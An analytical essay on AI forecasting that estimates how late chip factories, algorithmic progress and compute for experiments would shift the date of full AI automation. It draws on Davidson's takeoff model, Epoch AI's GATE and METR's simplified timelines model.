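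| Ramp-up of production | No separate step; capacity responds gradually because each year's production adds to a stock | None; chips work as soon as the planner buys them |
| Response of chip research to larger budgets | Slow, because progress depends on cumulative spending | Immediate but weak, because progress depends on the current budget |
| Cap on yearly chip production | No fixed cap on quantity; spending cannot exceed 10% of world output | None, apart from the size of world output |
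| Cap on total computing capacity | None from factories; one training run can use only a limited share of the world's chips | 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because of heat |
| Loss of old chips | None | 30% a year |
| Effect of AI on expansion | Faster world growth raises the limit on chip spending | Higher world output gives the planner more to spend; the penalty for speed stays the same |

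## Why do existing chips and better algorithms reduce the delay?

While new chip factories are late, AI companies can still make progress by using a larger share of their existing chips for a single training run and by developing more efficient algorithms. Davidson's model and GATE include both effects. How much these effects shorten the delay depends on how much further companies can increase that share and how fast algorithms improve.

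### Giving one training run more of the world's chips

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that developers could raise the largest training run's share of the world's computing power by three to four orders of magnitude. He expected them to use up part of this increase by 2030, leaving one or two orders of magnitude. In his model, the share starts to climb quickly at wake-up and reaches about 10% a few years later.

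Davidson describes the share as rising roughly threefold a year, but he also gives its growth rate as 72%, which is a doubling each year in the continuous terms he uses. The doubling fits his other numbers, because it adds 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the difference between his 0.7 while the share can still rise and his 0.4 once it can't. At that pace, a share with room to grow tenfold reaches its limit in a little over three years.

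Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so we can only roughly estimate what share of the world's AI chips one run uses today. The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 and, at the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, now has about 35 million. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. He supposes that its larger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that its next big model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If those runs last equally long, they need roughly 100,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.3% and 1.4% of the world's AI chips.

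Developers would then have between 0.8 and 1.5 orders of magnitude left before they reach 10%. They would have more room by Davidson's own measure, because he counts chips of every kind.

A single company may not be able to go that far. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so each would have to use nearly all of its share on one run. A company with 8% of the world's chips that put half of them on one run would reach 4%, which is 3 to 14 times the shares estimated above. The largest data centre's share of the world's computing power is also rising slowly, because its capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, only a quarter faster than the world total.

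Companies have held back from larger training runs partly because they are risky. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies spend a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best training recipe before starting a long run. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A developer short of chips could still train a larger model on the chips it has, but would gain little by scaling up a poor recipe.

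Developers can raise the share of the world's chips used in a single run only up to a limit, so doing this shortens a delay only if they would otherwise have stayed below that limit. Suppose the world's chip stock stops growing for two years and ends up 0.8 orders of magnitude smaller than planned. If the run that reaches full automation would have used 1% of the chips, its developer can use 6% instead and lose no time. If the run would have used 10% anyway, the developer can't raise the share further, and by the delay formula full automation comes about eight months later when algorithms improve sixfold a year. With the share doubling every year, developers would reach the limit in three to five years. Concentrating chips therefore prevents delay mainly in forecasts where full automation is close.

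Developers can also train for longer on the same chips. In *GATE*, the largest training run is a running total that the planner adds computation to every year. If the amount added has been tripling each year and then stops growing, another year on the same chips still doubles the total. The year after that increases the total by only half.

A trained system can also make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer on each task. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Adding this tradeoff to his model brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

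### Why better algorithms help at once and better chips do not

A new chip design improves only the chips that factories make from then on, whereas a better algorithm also improves the chips already in data centres. *GATE* expresses the difference in its equation for how effective compute, C, changes over time:

change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

S is the efficiency of algorithms, H is the computing power that a dollar of new chips provides, I is yearly spending on new chips after the penalty for fast expansion, and δ is the share of old chips lost each year, 30%. S raises the value of the whole stock of chips through the first term and the value of new chips through the last term. H appears only in the last term, so it affects only new chips.

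Suppose chip makers normally expand the stock 2.6-fold in a year, which requires deliveries of about 1.9 times the stock at the start of the year. If the new chips provided twice as much computing power per dollar, total computing power at the end of the year would be about 70% higher than normal. If algorithms instead became twice as efficient, effective compute would be 100% higher. If no new chips arrived, better algorithms would still double the effective compute of the surviving chips, but a better chip design would add nothing.

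Now suppose deliveries stop for a year, which makes the last term zero. Losses at a steady 30% rate leave 74% of the chips, since they apply to a shrinking stock. What happens to effective compute then depends on how fast algorithms improve:

| Algorithmic progress in a year | Effective compute after a year with no new chips | After an ordinary year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold (Davidson's 2023 assumption) | 0.98 times the start | 3.4 times | 12 months |
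| 1.7-fold (GATE's initial rate) | 1.3 times | 4.4 times | 10 months |
| 3-fold | 2.2 times | 7.8 times | 7 months |
| 6-fold | 4.4 times | 15.6 times | 5.5 months |

The last column shows how long developers need to make up the shortfall once deliveries resume and the stock again grows 2.6-fold a year. These are hand calculations from the equation, not GATE output. The delays are longer than the earlier formulas give because those assumed the stock stays level during a pause. The assumed losses may be too high, though, since an owner who cannot buy replacements would keep obsolete chips running. Halving the loss rate cuts the delay in the last row to under five months.

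Algorithms need to improve by about 35% a year to offset the lost chips. Davidson's assumed rate is slightly lower, so a year without deliveries would delay full automation by a full year. Sixfold progress would cut that delay by more than half. The shortfall is a factor of 3.5 in every row. A developer whose largest training run uses a small enough share of its chips could offset this for training by giving that run 3.5 times as large a share of the remaining chips.

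Improvements other than greater raw computing capacity also make a stock of chips more useful for running AI systems. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference may come from features of the newest chips, which a delivery freeze would delay.

### How fast algorithms have improved

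The sixfold rate comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), written with two researchers at Google DeepMind. Models reach the top score on most benchmarks within months or years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI therefore estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by fitting a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In this formula, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. With all the models on one scale, Epoch AI could estimate how much less training compute newer models need to reach a given ability.

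Earlier estimates of algorithmic progress were lower. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That study looked mainly at pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Newer models also go through long reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for success.

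MIRI's own estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025, based on a line fitted through the models that reached each level with the least compute. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum copy of the article, objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. Without those two models, the commenter expected a result close to earlier work. The objection matters here because only advances at the frontier bring full automation closer, and they are harder than catching up with an inefficient model.

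Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure from a controlled experiment. They trained small models using each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given ability 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, progress was about 1.9-fold a year. This is probably too low for the leading companies, since the experiment left out secret methods and reinforcement learning, and its largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP.

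*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining results back to its first Claude model. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less, and some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

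Kaplan's data also show how much ability developers add after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 were equally good at predicting text, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were also almost equal after pretraining, but scored 127 and 142.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the previous two years, and linked the faster growth to reinforcement learning.

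Some of this gain comes from spending more compute on reinforcement learning rather than from better methods. That cannot explain the Claude figures because, as backslashN notes, Anthropic has said that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning. Distillation might explain part of them. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have trained one of its Opus models partly on the outputs of a larger model, in which case the Opus model's low compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

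Anthropic also had a policy reason to publish the figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish used them to argue that AI regulation should lower its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. This change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the claim more credible, but it also means other companies' progress may be slower.

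If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, as McCandlish says, they have probably underestimated algorithmic progress. For example, if their compute estimates were right for 2024 models but four times too high for 2026 models, the true yearly rate of algorithmic progress would be twice the measured one. If they overestimated every year's models by the same factor, the measured rate would still be correct.

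### What this implies for a requirement near 10^36

Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, so algorithmic progress since then makes today's runs equivalent to larger runs with 2020 algorithms. The table shows the 2020 equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 at different rates of progress and compares it with the requirement. The dates assume that algorithmic progress continues at the same rate and that hardware adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The last column shows the delay if hardware growth halves permanently.

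| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Value of the run in 2020 FLOP | Remaining gap (orders of magnitude) | Years to close it | Delay if hardware growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold a year | 5 × 10^26 | 9.3 | 18 | 11 years |
| 1.9-fold a year | 4 × 10^27 | 8.4 | 12 | 5 years |
| 3-fold a year | 7 × 10^28 | 7.1 | 8 | 2.4 years |
| 3-fold until 2023, then 6-fold | 6 × 10^29 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 13 months |
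| 6-fold a year | 5 × 10^30 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 11 months |

Faster algorithmic progress reduces the delay because more of the gap has already been closed and hardware has to close less of what remains. If the largest run were 3 × 10^26 FLOP, every gap would be another half an order of magnitude smaller. The table leaves out the concentration of chips and AI's help with its own development, both of which would make the dates earlier.

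Davidson's slow rate now looks wrong. It would make a 10^26 FLOP training run in 2026 less than 200 times as valuable as the largest run of 2022, which is a smaller step than the 300-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Models have improved more in those four years than they did from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The fourth row is probably the best guide, because it uses the older and newer measurements for the years each covers best.

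With the fourth row's progress, training a fully capable system would take about 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP using today's algorithms. All the world's AI chips running at full speed could perform roughly 10^30 FLOP in a year. The training would take those chips about 170 years, so developers cannot meet the requirement just by concentrating existing chips on one training run. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year and hardware added nothing, developers would close the gap in eight years instead of 5.3. In this case, chip supply could therefore cause a delay of at most 2.7 years, provided that algorithms can keep that pace without more chips.

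The requirement could be lower than 10^36 effective FLOP. In Davidson's best guess, AI can perform 1% of cognitive tasks at 10^30 effective FLOP, about 6% at 5 × 10^30 and 20% at 10^32. If algorithms improved threefold a year, today's models would be at 7 × 10^28 effective FLOP and should perform well under 1% of tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that already do a growing part of the work of building their successors, which is hard to reconcile with a share that small. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, today's models would be almost exactly at the 6% level. The state of AI in 2026 therefore suggests either fast algorithmic progress or a lower requirement, and either would make the gap smaller.

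Davidson also ran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, which moved the median date from 2043 to 2034. That requirement is hard to reconcile with sixfold yearly algorithmic progress since 2020, because a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would already be equivalent to more than 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and no model can yet do every cognitive task. With threefold yearly progress, the requirement remains possible and the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. Developers might close one of those orders of magnitude by concentrating chips they already own.

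GATE's gap of 10.8 orders of magnitude may also be too large because its compute requirement may leave out recent algorithmic progress. *GATE* sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 at the start of the simulation, so its default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP assumes 2025 algorithms. If Epoch AI carried over Cotra's estimate for 2020 algorithms, it should have adjusted for five years of progress. That would lower the requirement to about 10^34 FLOP if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Cotra's range was very wide, though, so users who want a cautious case could still justify the higher number.

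### Where the gains could run out

Algorithmic progress may slow as it nears a limit. GATE caps algorithmic efficiency, so progress slows to half its initial rate once efficiency has risen 100-fold. If efficiency initially grew sixfold a year, it would rise by 2.5 orders of magnitude in five years instead of 3.9, and by 3.4 in ten years instead of 7.8. A one-year pause in hardware growth would then cause a delay of about six months once algorithmic progress had slowed to half its initial rate, compared with four months at the start. Epoch AI defends a cap by noting that computer scientists have proved many standard algorithms cannot run any faster. It is unclear whether such proofs are very relevant to training AI, and the recent measurements show progress speeding up.

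Data could be a more immediate limit. Most of the gain that Patel and Han measured came from better datasets, and Davidson noted in 2023 that the supply of high-quality data, unlike the other inputs, was not doubling every one to three years. Companies can use AI to write new training data, but they need chips to do so.

Some algorithms also help mainly in large training runs, so a hardware delay also delays their benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% of compute in a small run and 75% in one 100,000 times larger. He guesses that this has little effect on companies' own measurements, because companies probably repeat those measurements every few months at their current scale.

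Benchmarks may also exaggerate how close AI is to doing all paid work. Epoch AI's method reduces ability to one number, although its own results show that models have different strengths. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as implied by benchmark scores, with the length OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI estimates that task lengths double about every five months, so a 33-fold difference is roughly two years of progress.

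A constant two-year lead would postpone the date without changing the measured rate of progress. But Naam finds the lead is growing, and 机器之心 reports a similar mismatch. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while scores on the capability index have not sped up nearly as much. Developers may be tuning models to tests, or the tests may miss what makes real work hard.

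Suppose real algorithmic progress since 2023 has been half as fast as the benchmarks suggest, at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. The remaining gap to full automation would then be 7.4 orders of magnitude instead of 6.2. A year without new chips would delay full automation by about eight months instead of 5.5, and permanently halving hardware growth would delay it by more than three years instead of 13 months.

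## Does algorithmic progress slow down when compute does?

Most of the delays calculated above are short because algorithms keep improving while chip factories are late. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. To test an idea, a researcher typically trains one model with the change and one without it, then repeats the comparison with larger models to check that the gain lasts. A company with too few chips has to run fewer or smaller tests. Epoch AI warned in its 2025 article on lead times that this would make new algorithms harder to find.

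Whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute could have a large effect on the date. In the earlier example, hardware and algorithms each add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so closing a gap of 3 orders of magnitude takes three years. Halving hardware growth lengthens that to four years, or to six if algorithmic progress halves too.

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both treat experiment compute as an input to research, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The hand estimates above for those two models hold algorithmic progress fixed, so they leave out any slowdown in that progress from having less compute for experiments.

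### Why algorithms need more and more experiments

Economists often describe research with an equation in which effort produces discoveries but discoveries get harder to make. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

yearly gain in S = k × S^(1 − β) × E^λ

S is the efficiency of algorithms, E is experiment compute and k is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of S, which is k × E^λ ÷ S^β. As S rises, the same number of experiments brings a smaller percentage gain, so E has to keep growing to hold progress steady. In the long run,

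growth rate of S = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, which means ten times as many experiments make algorithms about nine times as efficient. If growth in experiment compute halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

Algorithmic progress slows when compute does, but its rate does not halve at once. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and experiment compute stops growing for a year. Researchers can still run as many tests as before, so algorithms improve by about 0.33 orders of magnitude that year instead of 0.5. Progress then stays below its old pace for a while after new chips arrive. With a gap of 3, a one-year pause at the start delays full automation by almost a year, compared with six months if algorithms were unaffected. A pause in the final year before full automation delays it by about ten months.

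Research also needs people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research staff, L, and a share α that sets how much staff matter relative to experiments:

growth rate of S = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L]

They use an estimate of 0.67 for α at OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that rate while compute growth halves, they calculate that the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 45% more slowly, compared with 50% in their main model. They conclude that staff make little difference. But most of the 45% comes from smaller training runs, which hiring can't make up for. Algorithmic progress alone slows by only 27% when hardware growth drops from 0.5 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.

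Other forecasters give staff a much smaller share. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which the researcher Thomas Kwa built, puts it between 12% and 35%, though Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses. At the middle of that range, halving hardware growth slows algorithmic progress by 44%. The table applies each estimate to the worked example.

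| Fall in algorithmic progress when hardware growth halves | Arrival with a gap of 3 | Arrival with a gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 10.7 years |
| 27% (staff share of 67%) | 4.9 years | 13 years |
| 44% (staff share of 23.5%) | 5.7 years | 15.2 years |
| 50% (experiments only) | 6 years | 16 years |

If hardware doesn't slow down, the two gaps close in three years and eight years. Even the weakest link between hardware and algorithmic progress therefore nearly doubles the delay for both.

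Companies also need chips for experiments, which limits how much they can gain by moving existing chips into one large training run. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute, following an Epoch AI estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Doubling the share for training would take only 11% of the chips used for experiments, but raising it sixfold would take more than half. Based on the staff shares above, the sixfold increase would slow research by roughly a quarter to a half. A company could do this just before its final training run, but would lose much more research progress by doing it years earlier.

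### Evidence from time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower compute growth would delay AI that can do month-long software tasks by four years. They base this on the fact that, from 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the length of tasks its models could complete grew at steady and nearly equal rates. If task length depends on compute as it does in their equations, cutting compute growth by a given percentage cuts the growth of task length by the same percentage.

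One partial test of how compute affects capability used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained several sizes with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect the amount of compute. Across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase in training compute made the tasks a model could complete about 2.8 times longer. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too little data for their size.

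The test supports the claim that the length of tasks AI can complete grows predictably with training compute. It provides no evidence on whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, the assumption that doubles or triples the delay. The historical trend can't show this either, because chips, staff and algorithms all grew together. The same trend is consistent with the view that researchers' talent matters most.

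A slowdown in compute growth would provide better evidence, but the leading companies have not had one. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that OpenAI expected its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity would be growing 2.5-fold a year.

### How easily researchers can replace chips

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to researchers, σ is the percentage by which a company shifts its mix towards researchers. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually run out of useful work. A common formula for the pace of research, with equal weight on both inputs, is

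pace = [½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of E × L. The table shows how three changes in the inputs affect the pace, which starts at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Half the chips | Half the chips, ten times the researchers | Same chips, unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
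| 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 0.73 | 4.1 | No limit |

If the number of researchers stays the same, halving the chips slows algorithmic progress by about 30% at almost any elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. The elasticity matters when the number of researchers grows, as it would if AI could do their work. With ten times as many researchers and half the chips, progress would be slightly slower than before at an elasticity of 0.5, but more than twice as fast at an elasticity of 1.

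Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers directly. They collected 27 observations of headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimated compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could see how strongly each company shifted towards it. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other.

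They then repeated the estimate, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

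Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. A few months later, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experiments used nine times as much compute as training. The estimates would not change if the one-third ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they would if the true ratio shifted over the decade. The assumption weakens the second estimate more, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Whitfill and Wu say that estimate could be badly wrong.

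### The case against a hard limit

Epoch AI argued that a shortage of experiments could stop AI from rapidly improving its own software, and illustrated this with an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. By the formula above, 0.7 means that even unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold with today's chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that a limit below tenfold is implausible, since such researchers could run smaller tests, stop bad ones early, choose better ideas and make every piece of software more efficient. Factories have far fewer options of this kind.

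Davidson also questions whether factory data can answer the question. Economists usually observe the ratio of workers to equipment changing by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data also don't show what happens when workers become smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Elasticities of substitution estimated over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful.

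Davidson's most useful argument for hardware lags concerns the size of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because companies use the savings to train stronger models. Davidson responds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell over the previous decade, since training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence that chips hardly matter, because total experiment compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously over that decade.

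Davidson's best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. He expects compute to have little effect on the early stages of a software-driven acceleration and possibly a large effect later, when AI does 100,000 times as much research labour as people. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year.

### The AI Futures model

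AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes the limit on experiments. It estimates when AI could replace all of a company's programmers, then when AI could also match the best people at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model combines programmers and experiment compute in a formula like the one above, with an elasticity of about 0.87. Extra experiment compute has diminishing returns, so doubling it counts as about a 1.6-fold increase. The group estimates that unlimited programming labour could speed up research by anywhere from 2-fold to 201-fold, a range that covers almost every position in the debate.

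The model splits a company's chips among training, experiments and AI programmers in fixed proportions, so a shortage affects all three. It also assumes that compute growth slows in later years. METR's simpler version approximates this path with growth of 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, then a gradual decline to 1.25-fold by 2058. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the same group's work, projects that global compute growth will fall to 1.25-fold as early as 2031 because of shortages of lithography machines. It puts current growth at 2.2-fold, below the 2.6-fold that Epoch AI measured for the year to November 2026.

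If growth fell to 1.25-fold a year, hardware would add only 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. Closing a gap of 3 orders of magnitude would then take five years if algorithms kept adding 0.5 a year, about eight with a staff share of 67%, and 15 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to hardware growth.

AI Futures Project compared its model with the one behind *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. With median inputs, the date when AI outperforms the best programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of that five-year shift comes from slower growth in compute and staff, which the comparison does not separate, and about another comes from counting experiment compute as an input to research. A reader's summary of the model's sensitivity analysis lists the trend in task length as the main influence on when AI automates coding. It lists fewer experiments as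 one of several factors that could extend the period after coding is automated beyond six and a half years.

METR's version makes it possible to estimate the effect of slower compute growth by itself. It replaces the original's 33 parameters with eight and uses this equation:

yearly gain in S = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

In Kwa's model, AI research depends on both labour and compute. As AI becomes able to do more of the research and development work, people concentrate on the rest, so their labour counts for more. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of the work in 2032. Kwa found that labour's share of research hardly affects this date, because labour and compute both grow quickly. However, he did not vary the growth of compute. He expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall", which could happen if compute and staff growth slow around 2030.

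The table shows hand calculations using the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, which reach 99% in early 2033. Staff keep growing as he assumes. The middle column uses algorithmic progress from the undisturbed case, and in the last column it responds to compute.

| Change to compute growth | Delay if algorithms keep their pace | Delay by METR's equation |
|---|---|---|
| No growth during 2027, then METR's path | 7 months | 16 months |
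| Half of METR's rate from 2027 onwards | 2 years | 6 years |

A one-year pause delays the date by more than a year because METR expects compute to grow more slowly after 2029, so developers have to make up the lost year of 2.6-fold growth at lower rates. The permanent slowdown delays the date by three times as much when algorithmic progress slows too, the same multiple as in the simple example. These figures concern AI research work, which is automated before the economy as a whole in METR's model, and they would be smaller if labour had a larger share.

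### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

AI could reduce these delays by supplying research labour faster than companies can hire people. The extra labour needed depends on labour's share. If hardware growth falls from 0.5 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year and the elasticity is 1, then with a labour share of 67%, total research labour would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep algorithms improving at their old pace. With a share of 23.5%, it would have to grow about tenfold a year.

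The evidence from 2026 suggests growth between these figures. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, reports surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI multiplied their coding speed by 1.25 and, seven months later, by 4. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found that AI multiplied speed by only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates a factor of 2 and expects the gain above 1 to double every five months, which would bring the factor to about 6.3 a year later. Together with 1.6-fold growth in staff, this would increase programming labour fivefold in that year, which is enough in the first case and about half of what is needed in the second.

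Programming is only part of research, so the true growth in research labour is probably lower. Faster programmers also produce more ideas that need testing. In METR's simulations with the fastest automation, each human or AI programmer has much less compute in 2030 than today. Anthropic's recent acceleration may not show that AI labour can sustain progress without more chips, because its researchers were also getting more computing power at the time, as Tadepalli's objection to METR's assessment suggests.

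*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiment compute, training compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one can weaken the effect of better AI on further progress. Inference compute is the easiest to stretch, because more efficient algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If algorithms improved sixfold in a year and cut the compute needed to run AI by the same factor, a company that received no new chips could run six times as many AI researchers, but they would share the same experiment compute as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model, so its conditions for a software-driven acceleration cover only whether AI can replace human researchers. The paper calls this an important restriction and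 leaves a full account of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

The 2026 update to the AI Futures model adds another limit, which is that better training methods help only after a company has used them to train an AI model. The update therefore simulates the leading company's training run explicitly. This makes very fast progress less likely, and it lets the group estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the compute available for AI development. A late factory would have a similar effect. But the group had not revised its compute forecasts since December 2025, and one of its forecasters now expects more spending on chips than he did then.

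The case that AI labour can make up for scarce compute is strong once AI can do all of the research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. In the simple example, a lasting slowdown in chips also sets AI back by about three years of recent progress if algorithms slow with it. On Davidson and Houlden's estimate, AI systems could make up that delay within months, but only once they can do all of the research, and the shortage may postpone that point.

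## Does the lag matter more once AI can do the work?

A developer that has trained a fully capable AI system still needs enough chips to run it in all the jobs people now do. A late chip factory could therefore delay full automation even after training ends. It could also slow economic growth afterward, since an automated economy would probably spend much of its extra output on more chips.

### How many chips would replace the workforce?

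Davidson's best guess is that one copy of a fully capable system needs 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, which is about ten H100s. A copy can run 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so ten H100s would do the work of 4.4 people, or 2.3 chips per worker. The figure in *GATE* is much higher, at 10^24 effective FLOP a year for a digital worker on the hardest tasks. That is about 3 × 10^16 per second, or 32 H100s.

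The table multiplies each figure by the world's 3.6 billion workers and compares the result with the roughly 35 million H100 equivalents in use today. Davidson measures algorithmic efficiency from 2020 and Epoch AI from the start of 2025, so the last two rows count progress from those dates.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| H100s per worker | 2.3 | 32 |
| H100s to match the workforce | 8.2 billion | 114 billion |
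| Multiple of today's stock, with no algorithmic progress | 230 | 3,300 |
| Multiple if algorithms improved threefold a year | 0.3 | 360 |
| Multiple if they improved threefold a year until 2023 and sixfold since | 0.04 | 90 |

A multiple below 1 means that today's chips are more than enough. On Davidson's numbers and the faster rate of algorithmic progress, the world could already run a fully capable system in every job if someone could train one. At his own slower rate, it would fall short by a factor of about 44. GATE's numbers imply a shortage at either rate, but it would last only a year and a half to three years if chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. In both models, it takes longer to reach the computing power needed for training. Even at the faster rate of algorithmic progress, developers need more than five years to reach Davidson's training requirement and until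 about 2034 to reach GATE's default.

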